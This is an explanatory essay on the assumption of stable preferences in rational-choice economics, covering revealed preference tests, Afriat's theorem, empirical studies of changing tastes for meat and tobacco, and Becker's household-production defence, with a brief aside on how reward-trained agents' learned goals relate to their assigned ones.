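# Stable preferences in rational-choice models, and what preference change does to prediction and to goal-directed agents

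## What does it mean to assume that preferences are stable?

Rational-choice models explain behaviour by assuming that people choose the available option they rank highest. Most of these models also assume that the ranking stays the same from one choice to the next. If someone bought butter last year and margarine this year, the modeller looks for a change in prices, income, knowledge or something else other than taste. Economists call this the assumption of stable preferences or, in older writing, constant tastes. In its best-known defence, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977) held that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". Other economists have assumed much less, and the word "stable" covers several claims that a model may need separately.

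### Preferences and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". Ranking tea above coffee is a preference in this sense, but simply liking tea is not. The agent may rank X above Y (strict preference) or rank them as equally good (indifference). The notation X ≽ Y covers both cases and means that the agent considers X at least as good as Y. A choice point is an occasion on which the agent picks one of the available alternatives.

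Most models require two things of the ranking:

- Completeness: for any two alternatives, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X (or both).
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.

Real people's preferences are not always complete or transitive. A person may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Transitivity can fail when differences are too small to notice. In a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one grain of sugar more than the last, a drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups is indifferent between each cup and the next, but still prefers the unsugared cup at one end to the sweetest cup at the other.

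The usual argument that a rational agent's preferences should be transitive is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each exchange she favours. A dealer can trade her from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A, leaving her with her original stamp and thirty cents less. The pump works only if she keeps the same three preferences throughout. Someone who sees only the trades cannot tell whether her preferences are circular or changed along the way, so the consistency tests that economists apply to choices over time also assume stable preferences.

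A utility function assigns numbers to the options in a ranking, so that U(X) ≥ U(Y) exactly when X ≽ Y. Earlier economists thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure it, and economists came to treat the ranking as basic and the numbers as a way of writing it down. For choices without risk, giving three options the utilities 3, 2, 1 expresses the same preferences as giving them 100, 5, 0. When outcomes are uncertain, the gaps between the numbers also matter, because the agent weights each outcome's utility by its probability.

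### Why a coffee drinker might switch to tea

A woman goes to the same café every afternoon with £10. Coffee and tea cost £2 each, and she orders coffee. Some weeks later she orders tea. At least three things could explain the switch.

A shopper who switches from coffee to tea may be doing so because coffee has become more expensive. Suppose she has £10, and coffee and tea cost £2 each. She prefers coffee with £8 left to tea with £8 left, and tea with £8 left to coffee with £6 left. When the price of coffee rises to £4, she can no longer have coffee with £8 left, so she buys tea. She still ranks every pair of alternatives as she did before.

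She may instead have switched to tea because she learnt that coffee spoils her sleep, with prices unchanged. Suppose her utility is 10 for coffee followed by a good night, 7 for tea followed by a good night, and 2 for coffee followed by a bad night. If she thinks tea is harmless and puts the chance that coffee will keep her awake at one in ten, ordering coffee has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, compared with 7 for tea, so she orders coffee. Once she raises her estimate to nine in ten, the expected utility of coffee falls to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and she orders tea. Her preference between ordering coffee and ordering tea has reversed, but the utilities of the outcomes have not changed.

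The remaining possibility is that she came to like tea more. She now values tea with a good night at 11 and still values coffee with a good night at 10, so she would order tea even at the old prices and with her old beliefs about sleep. This is the only case in which a fundamental preference has changed. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2024) define a fundamental preference as one that does not rest on other preferences together with beliefs. Her preference for ordering tea after the news about sleep is derived from her wish to sleep well and her new belief about coffee. Stable preferences, in the sense that matters to most models, are fundamental preferences that stay the same across the choice points under study, though derived preferences may change whenever new information arrives.

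The three stories differ in what would bring her back to coffee. Restoring the old price would work in the first, and convincing her that the sleep warning was a mistake would work in the second. Neither would undo her new liking for tea in the third.

News can also change a fundamental preference. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of an outgoing person who loses all taste for company after a letter tells him that someone he loved has died. The letter caused the change, but his new preference does not follow from an older one combined with the contents of the letter. The philosopher Richard Bradley has doubted whether any preferences are fundamental, since even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs about the circumstances. Strohmaier and Messerli answer that if every preference rested on another, the chain would have to run in a circle or go on forever,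 and a finite mind cannot hold an endless chain. That is a good reason to think that some preferences are fundamental, but it does not help much in finding out which. The woman's new liking for tea might be derived too, for example from a wish to join colleagues who drink it. Becker looked for such underlying preferences systematically. He treated market goods as ingredients of the things people ultimately value, and looked for stable preferences among those things.

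### Four claims that go by one name

Khalil's encyclopedia entry *Tastes* points out that economists who call tastes "fixed" may mean fixed over time for one person or fixed across people and cultures. Two other claims often accompany these: that preferences do not depend on the context of the choice, and that the economy under study does not shape them. Any one of these four claims can be false while the others are true.

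The claim in the café example is that preferences are constant over time. The classic statement of this assumption's limits is in Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890. His law of diminishing marginal utility holds that the more of a thing a person has, the less he benefits from each further unit. In Marshall's example, a man buys six pounds of tea a year at 50 pence a pound, and the price must drop to 24 pence before he buys ten. Marshall adds that the law allows no time for "any alteration in the character or tastes of the man himself". A man's taste for good music grows the more of it he hears, but Marshall does not count this as an exception, because by the end of such a period the man is no longer the same. Marshall thus limits the law to periods too short for tastes to change, and does not claim that people stay the same.

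Stigler and Becker quote this passage but reject its exception for changes in taste. They think constant tastes can explain even the music lover, if listening builds a skill that makes later listening more rewarding. Their hypothesis is that widespread or persistent behaviour can be explained without the proviso that tastes remain the same. They grant that nobody can prove this directly, and ask readers to judge it by how much it helps to explain. This is a far bolder use of the assumption than Marshall's, and evidence that tastes change over a lifetime counts against it but not against his.

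Constancy across contexts can fail within a single evening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Another visitor stays for tea at a friend's house, but on the next visit goes home at once because the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Neither person's tastes have changed. Erna cares about not taking the last piece of fruit, and the other visitor learned something about his host from the longer menu. A modeler can keep the ranking constant by describing the alternatives more finely, as "an apple" and "the last apple", but the model then carries over less easily from one menu to another. Redescription is a less natural solution for the endowment effect, which Khalil also mentions, where people ask more for a thing they own than they would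 pay to get it. A model needs constancy across contexts whenever it uses choices from one set of alternatives to predict choices from a different set, however short the interval.

Stable preferences need not be similar across people, and the ordinary theory of market demand does not assume that they are. Marshall observes that in a large market the peculiarities of rich and poor, old and young offset one another, so total sales respond smoothly to price. His demand schedule does require the mix of buyers and their tastes to hold steady for the period it covers. The schedule can also shift without a change in anyone's tastes. For example, a failed coffee harvest raises the prices that people will pay for tea, as in the café example but across a whole market.

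The assumption that people have similar preferences matters when economists compare groups. Khalil asks why cohabitation lost its stigma in the United States and western Europe, and points to the contraceptive pill, the welfare state and women's employment, all of which reduced its disadvantages. He thinks that saying people there had become more humane would only raise the question of why others had not. He would keep similarity as a first approximation but drop the assumption that preferences stay constant over time, which is nearly the reverse of Marshall's approach.

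Economists call preferences exogenous when nothing inside the model alters them. Exogenous preferences can still change. A man's liking for sweets may fade with age whatever happens to the price of sugar, and an economist can add that change to the model from outside. Problems arise when firms or markets shape the tastes they serve, as John Kenneth Galbraith said of advertising. Khalil describes a monopolist who has taught customers to love a product more when it comes in the monopolist's own container. Breaking up the monopoly lowers the price but also removes something customers have learnt to want, and without a fixed set of tastes an economist cannot work out whether they gained. An economist forecasting next month's sales could ignore this difficulty, but judging a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences requires those preferences to be exogenous, at least with respect to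 that policy.

### States of mind or patterns of choice

What counts as a change in preference depends on what a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to the mind, and revealed preference theory still uses this idea. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish behaviourists, who take preferences to be constructs that re-describe what people do, from mentalists, who take them to be real states of mind that, like electrons, are not observed directly. According to Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, most philosophers working on decision theory are mentalists, while the behavioural reading is still common among economists.

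Suppose one economist models the woman in the café as having acquired a liking for tea, another models her as having the same tastes throughout but a growing skill at appreciating tea, and both models imply the same orders at every price. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, whose case for "mindless economics" Dietrich and List set out to rebut, hold that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. On their view, there is no further question of whether her tastes really changed. A mentalist thinks that one of the models may still be false, and that what the woman says about tea, or measurements of her body and brain, could help show which.

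Dietrich and List argue that a theory's content can go well beyond the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots, for example, but their theories are about how people lived. Dietrich and List add that no science has permanently settled what may count as its evidence. These are strong points against the claim that economics is only about choices, though an economist who only wants to forecast tea sales can accept them without changing how they work.

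The behavioural reading also has more careful defenders. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) concedes that the theory must admit the mental states that enter into how the agent sees her options, but maintains that preference itself can remain a matter of behaviour. The news about sleep shows why the concession is needed. If the modeller describes the options as "coffee" and "tea", the woman's preference has changed. If he writes "coffee, which she expects to keep her awake", she faces a new option and her preferences may not have changed. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* (Clarke 2020) doubts that there is a sharp line between the two camps. Still, anyone who separates fundamental from derived preferences has to attribute beliefs to the agent, and a list of her drink orders does not contain them.

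### Goals of artificial agents

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some mentalists attribute preferences to humans and perhaps to higher animals, but not to machines, even though a machine's behaviour may look like choice from a ranking. Functionalists identify a preference by the part it plays in producing behaviour, so they do not have this reason to exclude machines. Engineers can postpone the question by describing a system in terms of its reward function and its policy. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, the reward function is the numerical score that designers train the system to maximise. The policy is the rule, produced by training, that determines what the system does in each situation. Because the score is part of the training set-up, a policy may earn high scores without containing anything that represents the score as a goal.

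An imaginary program orders coffee for an office. Its assigned goal is to keep the shelf full as cheaply as possible, and its reward function subtracts one point for every pound spent and a hundred points for every day with an empty shelf. Throughout training, the cheapest supplier happens to be first on the list. The program learns to order from whichever supplier is listed first when stocks run low. This behaviour fits the assigned goal and the goal of buying from the first supplier equally well.

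Then a more expensive supplier moves to the top of the list, and the program starts to overspend. The reward function and the policy are the same as before. Only the list has changed, just as only the price changed when coffee went up at the café, though to the office it may look as if the program's goal has changed. Further training could replace the policy, and with it the goal that the behaviour fits, even if the office still wants exactly what it wanted before. If a system takes instructions in words, the operator can also give it a new goal by typing a sentence. The policy stays the same because it already covers how to respond to instructions.

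## How do fixed preferences turn past choices into predictions?

Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted to "start anew" and drop utility from the theory of demand. His method uses a record of what someone bought at known prices to work out which purchases at other prices would contradict that record, provided that her preferences stay the same.

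### Two shopping trips

A woman has £10 to spend on apples at £2 a kilo and pears at £1 a kilo. She buys 4 kilos of apples and 2 of pears, written (4, 2). She could have bought any other combination costing £10 or less, so economists call (4, 2) "revealed preferred" to them. If she always prefers more fruit to less, she also strictly prefers (4, 2) to any combination costing less than £10, since she could have bought that combination and spent the rest on more fruit.

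A week later apples cost £1 and pears £2, and she again has £10. The old bundle now costs 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = £8. She can afford it with £2 to spare, so she must strictly prefer whatever she buys with her £10 to (4, 2). That rules out every bundle she could have bought the week before, because she ranked none of them above (4, 2).

Let y be the number of kilos of pears she buys. If she spends the whole £10, she gets 10 − 2y kilos of apples. At last week's prices this bundle would have cost 2(10 − 2y) + y = 20 − 3y pounds, which is £10 or less when y is at least 3⅓. On the new budget line y can be anything from 0 to 5, so consistency excludes the third of the line where y is at least 3⅓, and the theory predicts that she will buy less than 3⅓ kilos of pears.

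This prediction is modest, since a shopper who picked a point on the line at random would satisfy it two times out of three. Economists who want to predict an exact purchase have to assume more about the utility function. The common Cobb-Douglas form implies that people spend a fixed share of their budget on each good. The woman spent 80% of her money on apples the first time, so on this assumption she will now buy (8, 1).

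Suppose she buys (6, 2) instead, spending 60% of her money on apples. This purchase is consistent with stable preferences, because (6, 2) would have cost £14 the week before, when she had only £10. It conflicts only with the assumed form of the utility function, which fixes the share of her money she spends on each good. An economist would conclude that her tastes had changed only by insisting on those fixed shares.

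### The axioms and Afriat's theorem

Samuelson's weak axiom applies the same reasoning to any pair of purchases. On occasion t, a consumer faces prices pₜ and buys bundle xₜ, and pₜ·xₛ is the cost at those prices of the bundle she buys on occasion s. If pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ and the two bundles differ, the axiom requires that pₛ·xₛ < pₛ·xₜ. This means that if she bought xₜ when she could have afforded xₛ, she will buy xₛ only when she cannot afford xₜ.

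With three or more goods, a shopper can satisfy this for every pair of purchases and still make choices that form a cycle, like the stamp collector's. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) therefore applies to chains of such comparisons. If a chain leads from xₜ to xₛ, then xₜ must not have cost strictly less than xₛ when she bought xₛ. GARP also permits ties, so a shopper may buy different bundles on two visits with the same prices and budget if she likes them equally.

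Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this condition is all that utility maximisation requires of a finite record of purchases. His theorem makes three statements equivalent:

- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers Uₜ and λₜ > 0, one pair for each purchase, such that Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every s and t.
- There is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function for which every purchase was the best that the shopper could afford.

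Uₜ is the utility of bundle t, and λₜ is the extra utility that one more pound would have brought on that occasion. The inequality limits how much better another bundle can be, given how much more it would have cost. If the woman buys (6, 2) on her second trip, that bundle would have cost £4 more than (4, 2) at the first week's prices, and (4, 2) costs £2 less than (6, 2) at the second week's prices. The inequalities are then U₂ ≤ U₁ + 4λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂. The values U₁ = 0, U₂ = 2 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfy both.

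We can also build a utility function from these numbers. Let the utility of a kilos of apples and b kilos of pears be the smaller of 2a + b − 10 and a + 2b − 8. On the first trip she bought (4, 2), which has utility 0, and no bundle she could afford had a higher utility. On the second she bought (6, 2), which has utility 2, and again no bundle she could afford had a higher one. Many other functions would fit the two purchases equally well.

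Now suppose she buys (2, 4) on the second trip. That bundle would have cost £8 the week before, so each time she passed over the other bundle although it was £2 cheaper. The inequalities become U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive, so no single increasing utility function can account for both trips.

Samuelson had hoped to do without utility, but Afriat's theorem brought it back. Alston and Chalfant (1992), in *Consumer Demand Analysis According to GARP*, describe revealed preference as having changed from a substitute for utility theory into a set of its observable implications. Some properties of the utility function have no such implications. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) explains that if purchases fit a utility function for which every bundle has a slightly better one nearby, they also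 fit a concave one, so such data cannot test for concavity.

The check is easy to run. *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media* (2016) reports that the computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of purchases. Researchers are still developing fast tests for other classes of preferences, as in *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability* (2026).

Real records often contain a few violations, and in the early 1970s Afriat proposed a measure of how serious they are. He shrank every budget to a fraction e of what the shopper spent, and counted one bundle as revealed preferred to another only if the other cost no more than that smaller sum. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. A consistent shopper scores 1. The woman who bought (4, 2) and then (2, 4) spent £10 each time when the other bundle cost £8, so the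 contradiction disappears when e falls to 0.8, which is her index. One reading is that she wasted up to a fifth of her money, though she wasted nothing if she had come to prefer pears.

### What a violation can show

If her tastes may change between the two trips, the theory doesn't rule out any choice on the second. One utility function can rank (4, 2) highest in the first week and another can rank (2, 4) highest in the second without contradiction. The prediction that she would buy less than 3⅓ kilos of pears came from requiring one function to cover both trips.

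Stable preferences alone are not enough to predict choices from past ones. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that a consumer who is indifferent between all bundles could have made any purchases. To rule this out, the theory needs a further assumption, such as that consumers prefer more to less.

The prediction depends on several assumptions, so its failure does not show which of them is false. Burton and Young (1990), in *Changes in Consumer Preferences for Meat in Great Britain*, list poor theory (people do not maximise utility), poor data and unstable preferences as possible explanations. The woman who bought (2, 4) may have stopped liking apples, misread the price labels, or had a guest coming who likes pears. The shop's records would be the same in each case, so choosing between the explanations requires other evidence,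 such as her own account.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that tastes have stayed the same. Landsburg (1981), in *Taste Change in the United Kingdom, 1900-1955*, applied the test to British consumption and, as Chalfant and Alston later reported, noticed that it had little chance of finding a violation. A violation requires that people could have afforded each year's bundle in the other year, and when they grow richer every year, they could not have afforded this year's bundle last year. Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2003), in *Non-Parametric Engel Curves and Revealed Preference*, make the same point about aggregate data, where total spending moves so much more than relative prices that budget lines rarely cross.

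### Did people lose their taste for red meat?

By the 1980s Americans and Australians had come to eat less beef and more chicken. Many in the meat industry blamed worries about health, but chicken had also become cheaper in both countries, and beef more expensive. The cause mattered to the industry because advertising might win back customers whose tastes had changed, while cheaper production would do more to win back those who had only responded to prices.

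Chalfant and Alston (1987), in *Accounting for Changes in Tastes*, a working paper published the following year in the *Journal of Political Economy*, asked whether prices and total spending on meat could explain the whole shift. They had quarterly Australian figures for five meats, covering 72 quarters from 1967 to 1984, and two sets of annual American figures, the longer running from 1947 to 1983. The American data contained no violations of the weak axiom. In the Australian data, two pairs of quarters violated it by tiny margins. In one pair, the bundle people passed over was cheaper by 0.007% in one quarter and by 0.08% in the other. Small changes to the mutton figures for two quarters removed both violations, and mutton was not the meat that people were supposed to be turning to or from.

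Chalfant and Alston concluded that earlier studies had found taste change because they assumed a particular form for the demand equations, much like the economist who expected the woman to spend 80% of her money on apples. They also checked whether their own test had a reasonable chance of detecting inconsistent choices. In 1,088 of the 2,556 pairs of Australian quarters, people could have afforded the later bundle on the earlier occasion, compared with 73 of 666 pairs in the longer American series. The Australian result is therefore stronger evidence, although it treats a whole nation as one shopper and assumes a separate budget for meat.

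Even with many comparable purchases, the test can miss a large change in tastes or make one look trivial. Alston and Chalfant adapt an example from Gross. A consumer with $10,000 spends a tenth of it on the first of two goods and nine tenths on the second, at prices of $99 and $101. Her tastes then reverse, and at prices of $100 each she spends nine tenths of the same budget on the first good. The later bundle would have cost $9,920 at the earlier prices, and the earlier bundle costs about $9,921 at the later ones, so she violates the axiom. But her efficiency index is about 0.992, and if she had bought 90.81 units of the first good in the second period instead of 90, there would have been no violation. The woman buying fruit changed her spending less but scored 0.8, because the prices she faced had changed far more. A high index is therefore weak evidence of how much tastes have changed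 unless relative prices have moved a good deal.

This makes the tiny violations Chalfant and Alston found weaker evidence that tastes were stable. Their finding still shows that explaining the data doesn't require a change in tastes, which is a useful check on confident claims about health scares.

Burton and Young got similar results for Britain, using household surveys of meat and fish purchases from 1960 to 1987. Only 6 of 6,216 pairs of quarters broke the weak axiom, and very small measurement errors could explain those violations, so fixed tastes could account for the purchases. But when they fitted standard demand equations with and without a trend for tastes, the equations with the trend fitted better. These equations assume a particular form, so Chalfant and Alston's objection applies to them too.

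### Allowing tastes to change a little

Economists can also let tastes change and ask how much change is needed to explain the data. Alston and Chalfant describe how Sakong and Hayes did this by looking for the smallest shifts in demand that would reconcile a record of purchases with reasonable responses to income. American purchases of beef, pork and chicken satisfied GARP, but Sakong and Hayes found some violations when they also required that people not buy less of a meat as they grew richer.

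Alston and Chalfant tried the method on Australian data for 1977 to 1988, assuming that purchases of every meat grow in proportion to total meat spending. The smallest shifts added up to 0.57 kilos towards beef and 0.97 kilos away from chicken, the opposite of what the health story predicts. A single unusual quarter could produce or remove either result, and they warned against giving the results much weight.

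Adams, Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2015) worked out a more general version in *Prices versus preferences* and applied it to smoking. In their model, a consumer's utility at time t is v(q) + αₜq₁, where q is her whole bundle, q₁ is the amount of one good (tobacco) and v never changes. All change in taste goes into αₜ, which raises or lowers the value of each extra unit of tobacco. A person whose taste has changed in this way behaves exactly like someone with the old tastes who faces a different price. This "virtual price" equals the actual price minus αₜ/λₜ, where λₜ is again the value of an extra pound. A successful anti-smoking campaign lowers αₜ and so raises the virtual price, which has the same effect as a tax on tobacco.

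In the example of the two shopping trips, the model can explain the purchase of (2, 4) by a new liking for pears that is strong enough to lower their virtual price from the actual £2 to below £1. A new dislike of apples would explain it equally well if it raised their virtual price from £1 to above £2. The purchases don't show which change happened, so the economist has to decide in advance which good to allow a change of taste for.

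Adams and colleagues show that a change of taste for just one good can explain any record of purchases, as long as the quantity of that good is different every time. They prove this by setting the good's virtual price so high that it dominates every comparison of cost. Whichever bundle contains more of the good then counts as preferred, and a ranking by quantity cannot be circular. Such data therefore cannot refute the model. Adams and colleagues instead use it to measure the change in taste, selecting the set of αs with the smallest sum of squares.

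Their data come from the UK Family Expenditure Survey, at two-year intervals from 1980 to 2000. The survey does not return to the same households, so they followed the generation aged 25 to 35 in 1980, split into those who had left school by 15 and those who had stayed on. Within each group, they ranked people by tobacco's share of their spending and used the rankings to track light, moderate and heavy smokers, assuming that changes in taste did not alter the order. To make budget lines cross, they estimated what each group would buy if its budget were just enough to afford its previous bundle at the new prices.

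Tobacco became much more expensive relative to other goods over these years. Moderate smokers with less schooling cut tobacco from an estimated 8.3% of their spending to 6.7%, and those with more schooling cut it from 3.6% to 0.6%. Adams and colleagues report that price alone could not explain the fall in any group, and that tastes changed more among smokers with more schooling. This difference was statistically significant for light and moderate smokers but not for heavy ones. In several years, the tastes of heavy smokers with less schooling were not measurably different from their tastes at the start.

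Alston and Chalfant note that with only two goods, choices can violate stable preferences only when people buy more of the good that has become more expensive and less of the one that has become cheaper. The tobacco study has two goods, tobacco and everything else in the budget, so a steady fall in smoking as tobacco became more expensive could not have counted against stable tastes, however steep it was. The changes in taste must come from years when a group's smoking did not move in the opposite direction to the price, or from comparisons between the six groups, because the method requires all six to share a single function v. Some of the measured change may therefore be a difference between people rather than a change in anyone's tastes.

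Studies that estimate the effect of price from changes in tobacco tax have a different weakness. *Price Isn't Everything*, by Rees-Jones and Rozema, finds that when American states raise cigarette taxes, they also tend to spend more on anti-smoking measures and restrict where people may smoke, and the news media cover smoking more. Someone who quits smoking that year may be responding to any of these, but a study that looks only at the tax will attribute the decision entirely to price.

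Other restrictions concern when and how preferences change. *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media* looks for the date when one utility function replaced another, and *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models* (2023) develops tests for people who make plans they will later prefer to abandon. Both exclude some patterns of choice, while a theory that let tastes change freely could not exclude any.

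Neither these tests nor the tobacco study can distinguish a change in fundamental preferences from a response to new information. In 1996, 83.3% of the more educated and 72.4% of the less educated believed that smoking causes heart disease, and awareness had risen a great deal since 1984. A smoker who quits after learning this may care about her health as much as before, like the coffee drinker who heard that coffee spoils her sleep. Adams and colleagues count this as a change in her taste for tobacco, because they define tastes over the goods people buy. Stigler and Becker defined tastes over things such as health, so by their definition her tastes may not have changed.

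## How did Becker defend the assumption?

Gary Becker, who won the 1992 Nobel Prize in economics, defended the assumption of constant tastes mostly because he thought it helped economists explain more.

### A rule against easy explanations

Becker (1976), in *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior*, rests the economic approach on three assumptions: people maximise something, markets coordinate their plans, and preferences are stable. Economists had found out little about how preferences form, so he took them as given. He assumed that they change little over time and differ little between rich and poor or between societies. Assuming stable preferences gives economists a basis for predicting how people will respond to a change, and it keeps them from explaining away a failed prediction by claiming that preferences have shifted.

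Becker's example is the birth rate. Fertility rose sharply in the late 1940s and early 1950s, and a few years later began a long decline. Some writers attributed the rise to a renewed desire for large families and the decline to a reluctance to be tied down with many children. These explanations fit because the writers had inferred the desires from the births, so they would not have helped anyone in 1950 predict when the rise would end.

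Becker looked for costs instead, and he took a long time to find the right ones. Heckman (2015), in *Gary Becker*, recounts that in 1960 Becker treated children as durable goods, which richer families should want more of. He attributed their smaller families to better knowledge of contraception. The economist James Duesenberry objected that richer parents also spend more on each child, and Becker's colleague Jacob Mincer pointed to the earnings a mother gives up. Becker worked both points into later models, in which rising wages and rising spending per child make each further child more expensive. Those models imply that birth rates will fall where women become better educated, a testable prediction that does not follow from simply claiming that people now want fewer children.

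When people pass up an opportunity that looks profitable, such as a better-paid job in another town, Becker assumes that taking it has some drawback, financial or psychological, that outsiders cannot easily see. He does not explain the choice by irrationality or a change of values. He admits that this assumption completes the theory in an "almost tautological" way, and compares it to preserving the law of conservation of energy by assuming that some energy has gone to unobserved uses. He thinks Jeremy Bentham, who explained all conduct by pleasure and pain, often produced tautologies because he did not assume stable preferences and cared more about making his theory fit all behaviour than about what behaviour it ruled out.

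Becker answered that any such system has to be completed somehow, and that his way of completing it is useful because important theorems follow. One is that people buy less of a thing when its price rises, whether the price is money paid for eggs or time spent in a doctor's waiting room. Another is that punishment works like a tax on crime and reduces it. A third is that better-educated people should be healthier even though they spend less on medical care, and Becker thought the evidence available in 1976 supported this.

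This answer is convincing only if each supposed cost has other effects that economists can check. If a man turns down the distant job because he would lose his friends, people with few friends nearby should be more willing to move. If the refusal is the only evidence of the cost, the economist is assuming a cost just to explain the behavior, as Becker accuses others of doing with tastes. Some of the theorems also hold without all of Becker's assumptions. Heckman recalls that Becker himself showed in 1962 that even irrational shoppers will obey the law of demand, because a higher price limits what they can afford. The success of that law is therefore weak evidence for stable preferences.

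### Households as producers

Becker did not think that people have stable preferences for oranges, cars or medical care. He thought they have stable preferences for what these help to provide, such as health, prestige, sensual pleasure, benevolence or envy. Stigler and Becker call these objects of choice commodities, and treat each household as a small producer of them. The household maximises

U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where Zᵢ = fᵢ(market goods, time, human capital, other inputs).

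Each Z is a commodity, and each f describes how the household makes it. Human capital here means the skill and training of the household's members. Households can't buy commodities such as health or prestige directly, so these have no market price. They do have a shadow price, which is the full cost of producing one more unit. In the simplest case, this is the cost of the goods used to make that unit plus the value of the time spent making it.

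Suppose a woman cooks dinner at home, using £6 of ingredients and half an hour of her time. She could earn £20 an hour, so her time is worth £10 and the dinner costs her £16. She chooses it over an equally good restaurant meal at £20. If her wage rises to £40 an hour, the home-cooked dinner costs her £26 and she eats out, although food prices and her liking for home cooking are unchanged. An economist who tried to explain the switch by food prices and tastes alone would have to conclude that her tastes had changed.

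Becker thought that many supposed differences in character reflect differences in the value of people's time. When people in developing countries begin to hurry, he thought it more fruitful to point out that their time had become more valuable than to say, as some observers do, that they are copying an American compulsion. Stigler and Becker applied the same method to four kinds of behaviour that seem hard to explain without changing tastes: addiction, custom, responses to advertising, and fashion.

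### Music and heroin

Stigler and Becker suppose that Marshall's music lover values music appreciation, which he produces from his time and the skill he has built up through past listening. They call this skill consumption capital.

Suppose that a listener's appreciation of music equals his skill multiplied by his hours of listening, and that each hour costs him £20 in lost wages. At first his skill is 1, so a unit of appreciation takes an hour and has a shadow price of £20. Once his skill has doubled, a unit takes half an hour and costs £10. His response depends on his elasticity of demand for appreciation, which measures how strongly the quantity he demands responds to the price. With a constant elasticity of 1.5, halving the price multiplies the quantity by 2 to the power 1.5, or 2.83. Each unit now takes half as long, so his listening time rises by a factor of 1.41, say from ten hours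 a month to fourteen. His friends might well conclude that he has come to love music more, even though his preferences haven't changed.

If his elasticity is 0.5, appreciation rises by a factor of only 1.41 and his listening time falls to 0.71 of its earlier level. He now gets more appreciation from seven hours than he used to get from ten. In general, listening time is proportional to skill raised to the power (elasticity − 1), so greater skill increases listening time only if the elasticity is above one.

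Heroin works the other way. The commodity it produces is euphoria, and using it now leaves the user less able to produce euphoria later. Suppose a dose costs £20 and at first yields one unit of euphoria. When the user's capacity has halved, a unit takes two doses and costs £40. If her elasticity of demand for euphoria is 0.5, she ends up with 0.71 times as much euphoria as before but takes 1.41 times as much heroin, even though her utility function hasn't changed.

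| Skill or capacity | Elasticity | Shadow price | Appreciation or euphoria | Hours or doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 1.5 | £20 to £10 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 |
| Doubles | 0.5 | £20 to £10 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| Halves | 1.5 | £20 to £40 | × 0.35 | × 0.71 |
| Halves | 0.5 | £20 to £40 | × 0.71 | × 1.41 |

Stigler and Becker call an addiction beneficial if consumption adds to the stock of capital and harmful if consumption reduces that stock. They use "harmful" without implying that the user is making a mistake, and they hold that someone who foresaw all the consequences of taking heroin and still took it is better off than if someone had stopped her.

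Stigler and Becker argue that heroin use grows with exposure because the demand for euphoria is inelastic, which reverses the usual view that addicts respond little to price because they are addicted. When someone's use of a good is growing, a high elasticity therefore suggests a beneficial addiction and a low one a harmful addiction. A tax on a harmful addiction would mainly take money from addicts, while a tax on a beneficial one would mainly reduce consumption. On the numbers above, a lasting 10% rise in the price of heroin reduces use by about 5% and leaves addicts spending about 5% more. With an elasticity of 1.5, a 10% rise in the cost of an hour's listening reduces listening by about 13%.

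These calculations leave out the effect of present consumption on later costs. An hour of music now also saves time in later years, because it builds skill. Stigler and Becker subtract the value of this saving from the shadow price, so a unit of music costs even a beginner less than £20. The saving is largest for people with many years ahead of them, so Stigler and Becker expect addiction to music to be stronger among the young. For heroin, they add the later loss to the price. Someone who foresees this loss will use less while young and may never start.

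Stigler and Becker did not test these predictions on data in the article. The mechanism also depends on a stock of skill that nobody observes directly, and critics have complained that the modeller can therefore choose that stock freely.

### Why habits last

Stigler and Becker think that habit often serves a person's interest, because finding out about alternatives takes time and effort. John Stuart Mill, by contrast, thought that rulers act largely from the habits and traditions of their community and class, even against their own interest.

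Their example is a shopper who buys one unit of something in every period and can search for the cheapest seller. Let C be the cost of a search, p the price she finds, and δ the rate at which her seller's price drifts upwards from purchase to purchase after the search. If she makes r purchases between searches, the average price she pays is roughly p[1 + (r − 1)δ/2], and her search costs come to C/r per purchase. The sum is smallest when

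r = √(2C/(δp)).

Suppose a search costs £5, the lowest price is £10, and the price drifts up by 1% a week. Then r is 10. If she goes back to the same shop for ten weeks at a time, she pays about £11 a week, including searches, compared with £15 if she searched every week. She seems to shop out of habit and ignores small bargains elsewhere, but she is keeping her costs as low as she can.

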